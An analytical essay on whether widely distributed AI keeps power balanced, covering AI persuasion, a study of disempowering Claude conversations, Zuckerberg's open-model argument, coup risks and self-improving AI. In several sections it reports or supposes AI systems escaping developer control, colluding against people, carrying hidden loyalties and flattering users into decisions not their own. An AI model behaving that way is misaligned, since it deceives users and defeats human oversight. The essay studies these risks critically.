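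### AI research and persuasion

Short experiments may miss what people contribute to long projects. AI research is a good place to look for that contribution, because AI labs have the most capable models and a strong incentive to use them.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing while several agents work on separate pieces. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

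This figure describes OpenAI's own work. An intervention can be a researcher adding skill by correcting an agent's mistake, or supplying a goal by changing her mind about what she wants.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

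*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports such a test. Frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may prefer answers that resemble their own. Still, the result fits eWeek's description of OpenAI as a place where people choose the questions and agents do the work.

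Much of choosing a research question is skill, though it may look like supplying a goal. A laboratory that wants to cure a disease must still decide which protein to study first. People can make that decision well or badly, and an AI could learn to make it better than they do. If that happened, researchers would no longer improve the result by making this decision, just as people no longer do by choosing between chess engines.

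AI is already more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive even though the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as the professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

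The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Voters and customers rarely deal with an AI under those limits, so this comparison mainly helps explain the AI's advantage. All the conversations were in text, and a canvasser might do better face to face.

### Who makes the decisions?

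Data on how people use Claude give some idea of how much they delegate. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classified 77% of business uses through the company's programming interface as automation, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai, the chat service. These are again a company's figures about its own product, and the shares may well have changed because agents have improved a great deal since.

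Automating a task doesn't necessarily mean losing control of it. A shopkeeper who has Claude sort her invoices overnight has automated that job, but she still decides which bills to pay. Another shopkeeper may discuss a new lease with Claude for an hour, which looks like augmentation, and then do whatever it suggests. *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), added a separate measure of how much autonomy users give Claude.

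*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring who decides. Researchers at Anthropic, working with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from about a week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that he has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't true to his own values, or acts against those values. Losing a skill isn't disempowering by itself, because someone who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still go where he wants. Deferring to an expert, as most people do with a doctor, isn't disempowering by itself either.

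The researchers usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, so they mainly had an AI model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user. They also looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered, such as expressions of regret.

| What the AI could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
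| Actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Value judgments | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower people, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Some people asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

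These rates are low, so most people who chat with Claude are probably still making their own decisions. But the rates probably understate the problem, because someone who regrets following advice may never go back and tell the AI. Even at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Users also gave a thumbs-up to disempowering conversations more often than to others, so a company that trains its models on user approval could unintentionally make such conversations more common. In user-submitted feedback, they did become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers couldn't establish why.

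The study covers only individual consumers, so it leaves out most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. If a firm uses Claude to reject job applicants automatically, for example, the applicants have no conversations with Claude that researchers could check for signs of regret.

### Can people supply the goals if AI has all the skill?

Defenders of empowerment can accept that people's skills will stop improving the result. Zuckerberg wants each person's agent to share that person's goals, and those goals would matter even if the person contributed nothing else. An AI may know far more than a patient about the side effects of two treatments, but how much pain she would accept for an extra year of life depends on her.

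The experiments on human and AI teams could hardly detect what people contribute by choosing the goal, because the experimenter had already set it. Everyone judging hotel reviews was trying to spot the fakes. A real travel site must also decide how many honest reviews it is willing to delete to catch one more fake, and no accuracy score can settle that. Its manager could make this decision and leave the individual reviews to the AI. The manager would still be in charge, and the site would get the AI's 73% accuracy instead of the 69% reached when people could overrule it.

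Supplying a goal takes some knowledge. Suppose a woman asks an AI to arrange care for her elderly father. It compares twelve care homes and recommends the three safest, and she picks the one with a garden. Her father would gladly have accepted a higher risk of falling to stay in his own house. The AI assumes that safety comes first, and she doesn't notice the assumption because she has never looked into care herself. She makes the final choice, but the AI sets the most important goal. If she had known to ask about carers who visit people at home, the AI would have arranged that just as competently.

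A useful test is whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something else. The shopkeeper who automates her invoices passes it easily, because she can tell Claude to sort them another way. The woman in the example passes it for the garden but not for the house. A better assistant would have asked what her father wanted, and whether an assistant asks depends partly on how it is designed. Knowing the work also helps people notice what an AI has assumed, and many people learn the work by doing it themselves. So although deskilling isn't disempowering in itself, it can eventually make it harder for people to set the goals.

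Persuasion is a more direct threat. An AI that is better than a champion debater at changing people's minds might change what they ask it for, and then do exactly what they ask. This could happen even if the AI had no plans of its own. For example, a care company could pay for an assistant that recommends its homes. The woman would have no obvious way to tell that advice from honest advice, especially if it came with plenty of accurate information.

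Even people who know what they want may be unable to insist on it, because strong competition favours teams that don't have to keep their people in charge. The case that people are empowered by setting the goals is therefore stronger in private life, where competition is weak, than in places like trading firms and armies, where stopping to ask someone takes up valuable time.

### Open and closed models

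Chess offers a small comparison between open and closed systems. Stockfish is open source, and 18 of the 21 players who answered Nickel's 2014 survey were using it. Playing alone against human teams, it scored 44% over 48 games. Houdini, another popular engine, scored 31% over 13 games, and the private engine scored 50% over 30. These samples are small and the private engine had better hardware, so the results don't show that openness itself made a difference. But wide access did change the competition. Edwards says strong tournaments now sometimes end without a single win partly because most players can afford powerful equipment.

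Whether a person adds skill probably depends on how good the model is at the task, not on whether it is open. Someone using an open model that lags behind the best closed one may well add more than they would to the closed model's work. But this matters little if the closed model alone would still do better than the person and the open model together.

Openness probably matters more for goals. The woman looking for care could use a downloaded model that someone had retrained to ask about her father's wishes first, and no care company could pay the developer to change her copy. But users tend to approve of conversations that disempower them, so many who can choose any version may choose one that flatters them. A company that runs a closed model can reduce or introduce flattery for all its users at once.

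Closed services are also easier to study. *Who's in Charge?* could count harmful conversations because they all took place on Anthropic's service. Nobody could run the same check on models in people's homes unless the owners agreed to share their conversations. The paper covers only Claude, so its rates may not hold for open models, which people can modify in ways Anthropic doesn't allow.

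## If everyone had a superhuman AI, would power stay balanced?

Even if a person's AI serves her faithfully, she still has to deal with other people's AIs. Supporters of wide distribution think people with equally good AI could keep one another in check. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he expects justice to be fairer than it is now, when the two sides often differ in skill and resources. He also argues that a single firm with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but that if every firm had it, the economy would be more dynamic than it is today.

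Zuckerberg is right that no single AI could be benevolent to people with opposed values, but neither could many AIs. If a million personal agents bargain over where to build an airport, some people will still have to live under the flight path, most likely those whose agents had the least to bargain with. A single AI also wouldn't have to decide everything. It could leave religion and diet to individuals, just as a country with one army and one supreme court can. The better reason to want several AIs is that if a single one made a terrible mistake, nobody else would have the power to correct it.

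### Equal lawyers and unequal budgets

Giving everyone the same AI lawyer evens out skill but not resources. Economists often model contests such as lawsuits and lobbying with a simple formula, in which one side puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y:

chance of winning = x / (x + y)

Suppose, for illustration, that both sides use the same model, but one has 100 times as much compute as the other. The side with more compute then wins 99% of the time.

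Giving both sides equal models helps the poorer side a great deal, though it still loses nearly every case. With equal models, it wins about one case in 100. If the richer side instead had an exclusive model that did a thousand times as much with each unit of compute, the poorer side would win about one in 100,000.

The formula overstates the richer side's advantage in a real court, where facts and law also matter and extra effort eventually stops helping. A more general version raises x and y to a power k, where a smaller k means effort matters less. With the same 100 units against 1, the richer side wins 91% of the time if k is 0.5 and 61% if k is 0.1. So the lawyer argument works best where extra effort soon stops helping. Judges can make extra effort matter less in a lawsuit by limiting the length of filings or the time for argument, but nobody sets such limits in a price war or a military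 one.

People can also pool their resources. A hundred tenants with one unit of compute each would match the richer side if they sued together. This is probably the strongest version of Zuckerberg's argument, since individuals who are weak separately could still hold most of the compute between them. A landlord usually fights tenants one at a time, because the tenants don't know each other and organizing takes effort. Personal agents could find the other tenants, compare their leases and draft a joint claim in an afternoon.

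### Can everyone copy the best strategy?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), seven years before Zuckerberg's essay. He borrowed an idea from game theory about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

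Christiano applied this to a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group could copy whatever the AI did to gain influence, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people would keep 99% of the total. This assumes that for any strategy the AI might use, a group of people with similar resources has a matching one. The influence they gain must also be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

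The same reasoning applies to groups of people. If every group has aligned AI, a ruthless group can't grow at the expense of a kind one just by being cleverer, because the kind group's AI can find the same strategies. Each group would keep its share of influence.

Christiano spent much of the post on ways in which this could fail. Some of the main ones are:

- Alignment may be expensive. If an AI that serves people has to be slower or weaker than one that doesn't, people can't copy the stronger AI's strategies.
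- People are fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally frightening threat to make in return.
- Many people care little about the distant future. They may spend their resources now, while an AI with long-term goals keeps investing.
- People may make bad choices about AI. In the discussion under the post, Christiano said he was particularly worried that they would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

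In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, so it may lose to an AI that has no user to obey. Dai added that some of the best strategies may be too complicated for a person to understand and approve. Christiano replied that instead of giving the AI a narrow order, such as starting a car company, the user would ask it to make money and to make sure the user stayed in control of the company and its profits.

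That answers part of the objection, because the AI can now choose the methods. But the requirement that humans stay in control also held back team B in the contest between two teams of people and AI, because it rules out every strategy that works only if no human can interfere. Nobody can yet measure how much of a disadvantage this would be with superhuman AI.

Even if copying works perfectly, it only preserves the shares people have after their work has lost its value. Imagine a country where wages make up 60% of income and capital the other 40%. The poorest nine-tenths of people earn three-quarters of the wages but only a quarter of the capital income, which gives them 55% of all income. If influence follows income and AI makes human work worthless, their share of both falls to 25%. Everyone now has an excellent AI investment adviser, so the richest tenth can't pull further ahead, but everyone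 else stays at 25%.

They could not have avoided this by copying the rich earlier, because most of what they owned was their future work, which they couldn't sell in advance to buy shares. They would still have 90% of the votes, which don't depend on anyone's compute. A majority could therefore still tax capital and share out the proceeds, as long as elections still decided what the government did.

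### Does distribution solve the problem of control?

Many safety-minded critics think the argument about balance overlooks the problem of control. Power can stay balanced between people only if each person's AI does what that person wants, and nobody has shown how to guarantee this for superhuman AI. The timing of Zuckerberg's essay helped the critics, since it appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay report. Shimabukuro (2026), in a roundup of the day's reactions, quotes the news site Tech Times to the effect that letting people download an AI agent doesn't make it any safer if it escapes its developer's control.

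Zuckerberg's first reply is that wide use will solve the problem. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, developers must have worked out how to align them with individuals' interests.

Widespread use shows that people trust their agents, but not that the agents are trustworthy. Claude's users, for example, gave a thumbs-up to disempowering conversations more often than to other conversations. Everyday tasks also reveal little about how an agent would behave if it could seize something valuable unnoticed. Commercial pressure should still remove many faults, because people abandon products that visibly fail them, but it works much less well on faults that users can't see.

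His second reply is that many agents with different goals would check each other, as people and businesses do in an economy. Bostrom considered this idea in his 2017 paper on openness. If many AIs had similar strength, one that escaped human control might do less damage, because AIs still under human control could restrain it. But he found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness, because several AIs might balance one another without any of them serving people. He noted that fierce competition among modern humans did little for other hominid species.

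The AIs might also share a flaw. Suppose five AIs watch one another, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it turn against people. The chance that all five have one is 1 in 100,000 if the flaws are independent, but 10% if the AIs are copies of the same model. Bostrom thinks openness could make AIs more alike, because laboratories would build on the same code instead of inventing their own. So although openness would probably produce more developers, he can't say whether it would produce more diverse AIs.

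But independence helps only if an AI without the fault can stop one that has it. If each AI has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one of five independent AIs is faulty is 41%. If one faulty AI could release an unstoppable disease, having five would be worse than having one. Whether more AIs make people safer therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack, which differs between fields such as computer security and biology.

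AIs could also cooperate with each other against people. Axios mentions AI systems "comparing notes on message boards" among the events that preceded Zuckerberg's essay. This doesn't show that agents working for rival owners would cooperate against people, but a plan that relies on AIs to police each other needs a reason to expect they won't.

### Failures that no single AI causes

AIs can interact in ways that cause harm none of them intended. Bostrom cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Those programs were very simple, and he expects that advanced AIs that can plan could fail together in new ways.

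Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a much slower version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), in which companies replace their managers with AI and trade more and more with each other. Investors do well at first. But the companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people can't survive, even though no AI has seized power. If one company stopped, its competitors would take over its business, so Critch thinks safety researchers should study the whole process as well as each AI within it.

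Loyal AIs would warn the shareholders, who also need drinking water, but a warning helps only if the shareholders can act together. A shareholder who stops alone loses money and saves no water, because other companies use it instead. Loyal AIs might negotiate an agreement far faster than human diplomats, but somebody would have to enforce it.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. In the hopeful picture he describes, AIs with different goals compete for human customers by offering good deals, and none is strong enough to take over. He doubts this could last without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs and enforce the law. A less attractive comparison is 17th-century Europe, where small principalities hoped to survive by allying with a strong state. The AIs would be the strong states, and people would be the principalities. Even a stable balance could end if one AI, or a group of them,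 made a breakthrough.

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic federation in which billions of people have a say. Zuckerberg's choice between one AI that rules everyone and many that balance each other leaves out the democratic federation. Openness makes either kind of singleton less likely, and Bostrom thinks this loss of coordination might be catastrophic.

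### A closer race between developers

The balance of power also depends on what happens before anyone has superhuman AI. Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean that developers promptly publish their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If they did, no developer could easily get far ahead, so a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits for itself. OpenAI's founders hoped for this outcome.

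The same effect makes it harder to be careful. Bostrom imagines that a developer has a working superhuman AI but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a two-year lead, the developer can take the six months. If ten rivals are a few weeks behind, waiting means losing the lead. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. In a close race, developers also risk falling behind if they adopt safety measures that make their AI less capable. If safe AI ran a hundred times slower than unsafe AI, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

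Who the competition favours could also depend on what is scarce. When everyone has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so Bostrom expects openness to tie influence over AI more closely to the wealth and power that people and governments already have. But if compute is plentiful and only one crucial idea is missing, openness helps small groups, because they can add that idea to everything others have published.

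Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which a project needs several key ideas and every researcher is equally likely to have them. Suppose a small team has a 10% chance of finding each idea in time, and a team ten times its size has a 65% chance. If both work in secret and need five ideas, the large team is roughly 12,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of the ideas are already public, it is only 6.5 times as likely, which may be good or bad depending on who the small team is.

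Openness might calm the race in one way. Bostrom argues that if developers were firmly committed to sharing the benefits of AI, they would have less to fear from losing, and so less reason to put speed ahead of safety. He also thinks outsiders may be better than insiders at spotting dangers, because people deceive themselves more easily about the safety of their own AI than about its abilities. He recommends openness about safety methods, plans and goals, which lets outsiders help and supervise without giving every competitor the code.

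Overall, he thinks almost any form of openness is good in the short term, but that a closer race could increase the risk of human extinction in the long term. He calls this analysis tentative, and it predates today's open-weight releases. A company that publishes a model well after its rivals have built better ones tightens the race much less than a company that publishes every discovery immediately.

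### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

People who share Bostrom's worry about races might conclude that a few careful developers should keep the best AI to themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a reason to fear that outcome too, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who attempts a coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse. The three researchers argue that AI could remove this obstacle in several ways:

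- A head of state or company could replace human staff with AI that obeys only its leader.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, and it might stay hidden while ministries and armies came to depend on that model.
- A few people could have exclusive use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Sharing capabilities most directly counters exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to powerful AI, so that no small group has it alone. A legislature, a court or a rival company with comparable AI would be more likely to notice a plot and resist it. These bodies could also search a military system for secret loyalties, if the law let them examine it.

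This is a strong reason to share AI among institutions that can check each other, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody. A million citizens with good assistants could organize a protest, which matters in a coup, but they couldn't inspect the army's AI or stop a drone with a model on a laptop. Publishing a model's weights would let outsiders look for a secret loyalty in that model, though they might not find it. It wouldn't let them inspect a more capable model that the developer used only in-house.

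Zuckerberg writes that this last case, in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, would be the most dangerous scenario, however much the labs justified it as responsible. But the oversight he proposes for Meta's independent directors covers only releases, so it leaves open what Meta may do with a model it never releases.

He also wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models during training, and suggests that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. This would help officials find and repair weak points in power grids and other critical systems before attackers exploit them, but it would also give one government temporary exclusive access. If only the president's staff and the armed forces received the early versions, this would increase the risk that Davidson and colleagues describe. Giving congressional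 and judicial bodies access at the same time would reduce that risk.

### The self-improvement dilemma

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for a balance of power, and Zuckerberg describes the difficulty himself. Once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial compute to this will fall behind. But a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could become more powerful than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute, making it the single superintelligence he fears.

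To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the self-improving AI has 5% of the world's compute and makes it 100 times as efficient, while everyone else's stays the same. It then has the equivalent of 500 units against 95. In general, an AI with a share s of all compute and an efficiency m times that of everyone else outweighs the rest when

s > 1 / (m + 1)

With m at 100, anything above about 1% is enough.

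Zuckerberg suggests that several labs might develop self-improving AI at about the same time, so that their AIs would keep each other in check. He admits that people couldn't rely on those AIs to be benevolent. His main answer is that people must direct "the significant majority of intelligence". He says Meta and like-minded companies should build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of their compute to individuals' goals.

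But this answer equates compute with intelligence, and his dilemma arises because they differ. In the example, people direct 95% of the compute but only about 16% of the effective intelligence. To direct even half of the effective intelligence, they would have to limit the self-improving AI to 1% of the compute, which may be too little for its laboratory to remain competitive.

The answer can work if people's own agents get the improvements too. If everyone's compute becomes 100 times as efficient, people have 9,500 units against the AI's 500. The balance then depends on how quickly the improvements spread. Suppose the AI doubles its efficiency every month. If everyone else is two months behind, its 5% counts as 20 units against their 95. If they are five months behind, it counts as 160, more than everyone else combined. Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy each other's innovations within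 months. That is fast enough to keep an ordinary market competitive, but in this example it could be too slow to keep people in control.

Openness could help here, because publishing the improvements immediately would shorten the delay. It would also let every other developer start a self-improving AI of its own. But a laboratory with a five-month lead would have a strong incentive to keep its improvements secret. There is less cause for alarm if improvements become harder to find, because the followers could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its temporary advantage to stop them.

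Zuckerberg relies partly on supervision too. He wants the laboratories to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour. This is sensible, but it may require them to stop, and he also warns that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead. He accepts that a lead of more than a few months might leave time to make AI safer. His safeguard therefore depends on having a lead, as Bostrom's careful developer does, but his policy of wide distribution would tend to shrink that lead.

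Zuckerberg may make the dilemma look worse than it is when he writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". Such an AI could instead do research towards a goal that people had set, with people approving each new version before it ran. The approvals would slow the process, and a laboratory that skipped them could move faster. People could keep control this way only if the leading laboratories all agreed to it and could check that the others were complying.

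### Who controls the system that everyone uses?

Ben Goertzel, who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal. But he objects that users can be evenly matched against one another and still have no say over the system they all depend on. If Meta owns the machines that run everybody's agent and sets the licence terms, it keeps the power even though everyone has access. "This is home ownership in a company town," Goertzel writes, as quoted by Shimabukuro. He also points out exceptions to "everyone", such as export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

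The formula for contests shows how easily this can happen. Suppose Meta halves the compute behind every user's agent. In any lawsuit between two users, x and y both halve, so each side's chance of winning stays the same. The balance between users doesn't change, but all of them are weaker relative to Meta. In a lawsuit between a user and Meta, the user would be relying on an AI lawyer that Meta could slow down.

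*All Watched Over* (July 2026) raises the same problem for the whole industry. Developers make AI more capable by using more compute, data and power, so the best systems run in ever larger data centres instead of shrinking to fit in people's homes, as computers have done since the 1970s. Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". According to the essay, that country's ruler might be the company that owns the data centre, or the AI itself.

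Zuckerberg's partial reply is that he would like several frontier laboratories whose models have different values and can check each other. A user who distrusted Meta could switch to another company's agent. That gives people some power over each company, as long as they can take their records with them and the companies don't all want the same thing. The companies probably would want the same thing in some disputes, such as one over how to tax AI companies.

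Downloading a model gives people a more secure way to avoid depending on the company that made it. Fight for the Future (2026) calls open-source AI vital for defending against a future in which "oligarchs control everything". Meta can't slow down or rewrite a copy that someone else runs, and even people who never download one may get better terms because they could. But the copy still needs computers to run on, and Tech Policy Press notes that four companies other than Meta reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute.

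## How much power does a downloadable model give the person who holds it?

Someone who downloads a model has a copy that the developer can't take back. How much power this gives her depends on how good the model is and what computer she can run it on.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests of what models can do. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

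These scores could be off by several points, and Epoch AI's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. Epoch estimated the lag at three months in October 2025, but with scores this uncertain, the comparison is only weak evidence that the lag has grown.

Some tests suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photos and six to seven months for cyber skills. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. This might be because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. But private tests can also overstate the gap, because they often use copies of open models hosted by outside companies, and a badly run copy makes a model look worse than it is. The real lag is probably between four and eight months.

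The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June and found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

For most everyday jobs, the lag between open models and the best closed ones hardly matters. A tenant who wants help with her lease needs a model that reads leases correctly. Once an open model can do that, she has the ability for good, only a few months later than people who pay for the best closed model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. By contrast, they say nobody did economically valuable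 work with R1, the model from China's DeepSeek that startled the industry in January 2025.

In a contest, the open model stays behind, because by the time it matches the closed model, the closed model has improved again. The tenant can ignore the difference between a lag of four months and one of eight, but that difference could be decisive if AI began to improve itself. In the earlier example of an AI that doubles its efficiency every month, the AI outweighed everyone else combined once they were five months behind.

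### What it takes to run a model

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The amount of memory depends on how many parameters (trained numbers) the model has, and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round it to 4 bits, usually with only a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one good consumer graphics card. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and needs specialized chips called accelerators.

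| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One consumer card with 24 GB |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 117.5 GB | Two accelerators with 80 GB each |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators with 80 GB each |

The computer also needs memory for the conversation, so the real requirements are somewhat higher. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 70 accelerators instead of 18. Some large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion for each piece of text it produces. This makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold all 235 billion in memory.

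Epoch's four-month lag applies to the best open models, most of which are far too big for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year. On that estimate, someone with a good gaming computer can run a model roughly as capable as the best laboratories' models were a year ago.

Institutions can run much larger models. If an accelerator costs $30,000, the 18 needed for Kimi K3 cost $540,000, plus the equipment to connect them. The imagined city with $40 million to spend on a school or a substation could easily afford that. The tenant couldn't, but a few hundred tenants could share one system because most of them would use it for only a few minutes a day.

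She could also rent compute from a cloud company. Four companies reportedly own over 70% of the world's AI compute, but cloud companies rent out much of what they own, so many more people use it. With an open model, she can switch cloud companies if hers raises its price, but that doesn't help if they all refuse to serve her or a richer customer outbids her for the chips.

### Who uses open models?

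American companies use Chinese open models widely, but nobody knows exactly how much. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated this use for seven months, questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In a joint report, they concluded that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that no American open model competes on both price and performance.

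The committees relied partly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American requests there in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Worldwide, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in the week ending 22 November. Six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of these, or about 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

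OpenRouter's figures leave out the many firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out. Not all Chinese models have open weights, since Alibaba offers some of its strongest only as a service. But the committees warn that the figures could instead drastically understate how common downloadable models are, because they also leave out companies that run them on their own machines.

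OpenRouter's figures have a more basic limitation as evidence of who holds power, because they only count use on somebody else's computers. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). A developer who buys from DeepSeek saves a lot of money, but DeepSeek receives her data and can cut her off, just as OpenAI could. She can, however, move to another host or run the model herself.

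Closed models still earn most of the money. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports figures from Vercel, another service that connects developers to models. In August, open-weight models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens, up from 13% in April, but received only 14% of the spending, so customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models. Mozilla, which supports open models, estimates that worldwide they do about a third of AI work and collect about 4% of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*.

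Customers of closed models may be overpaying. a16z, a venture capital firm, cites economic research estimating that switching to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* reports that Pinterest fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen on its own data, and that its chief executive says open models cost it less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would.

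But Vercel's customers seem to shop around, so they are less likely to be wasting their money. Nine out of ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and the most common replacement was Anthropic's own Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September at twice the price of OpenAI's previous model, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models within two days. Customers appear to use cheap models where these are good enough and pay for the best ones on hard tasks. If so, open models have spread fastest in work where lagging behind the best models matters least.

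### What a copy gives that a service doesn't

In a July letter published by Microsoft (2026), technology companies called for wider use of open weights and argued that open models would give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". That control consists mainly of privacy, the freedom to modify the model, and protection against losing access to it.

Privacy matters most to people with powerful enemies. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she writes. A government could demand those records, or a spy could steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, nothing she writes has to leave it. Through the Human Rights Foundation, Gladstein helps activists use AI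 and has seen them build tools for organizing protests more securely and communicating when the internet goes down.

He adds that closed services usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people don't have, and that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model. That last claim is too strong, because a government can block the websites that host models. But a 15 GB file fits on a memory stick, so it's hard to keep out of a country for long.

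Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the kind of agent activists need. The hardware requirements are therefore hardest on the people who most need privacy. A dissident who rents a server to run a bigger model has to trust the server's owner, and the police may visit that owner. A closed service with a private mode, such as the one Zuckerberg has promised, might protect her better than a rented server, but she would have to trust the company's claim that it is private. Running a model on her own laptop is clearly safer only if the models it can run are good enough and nobody has broken into it.

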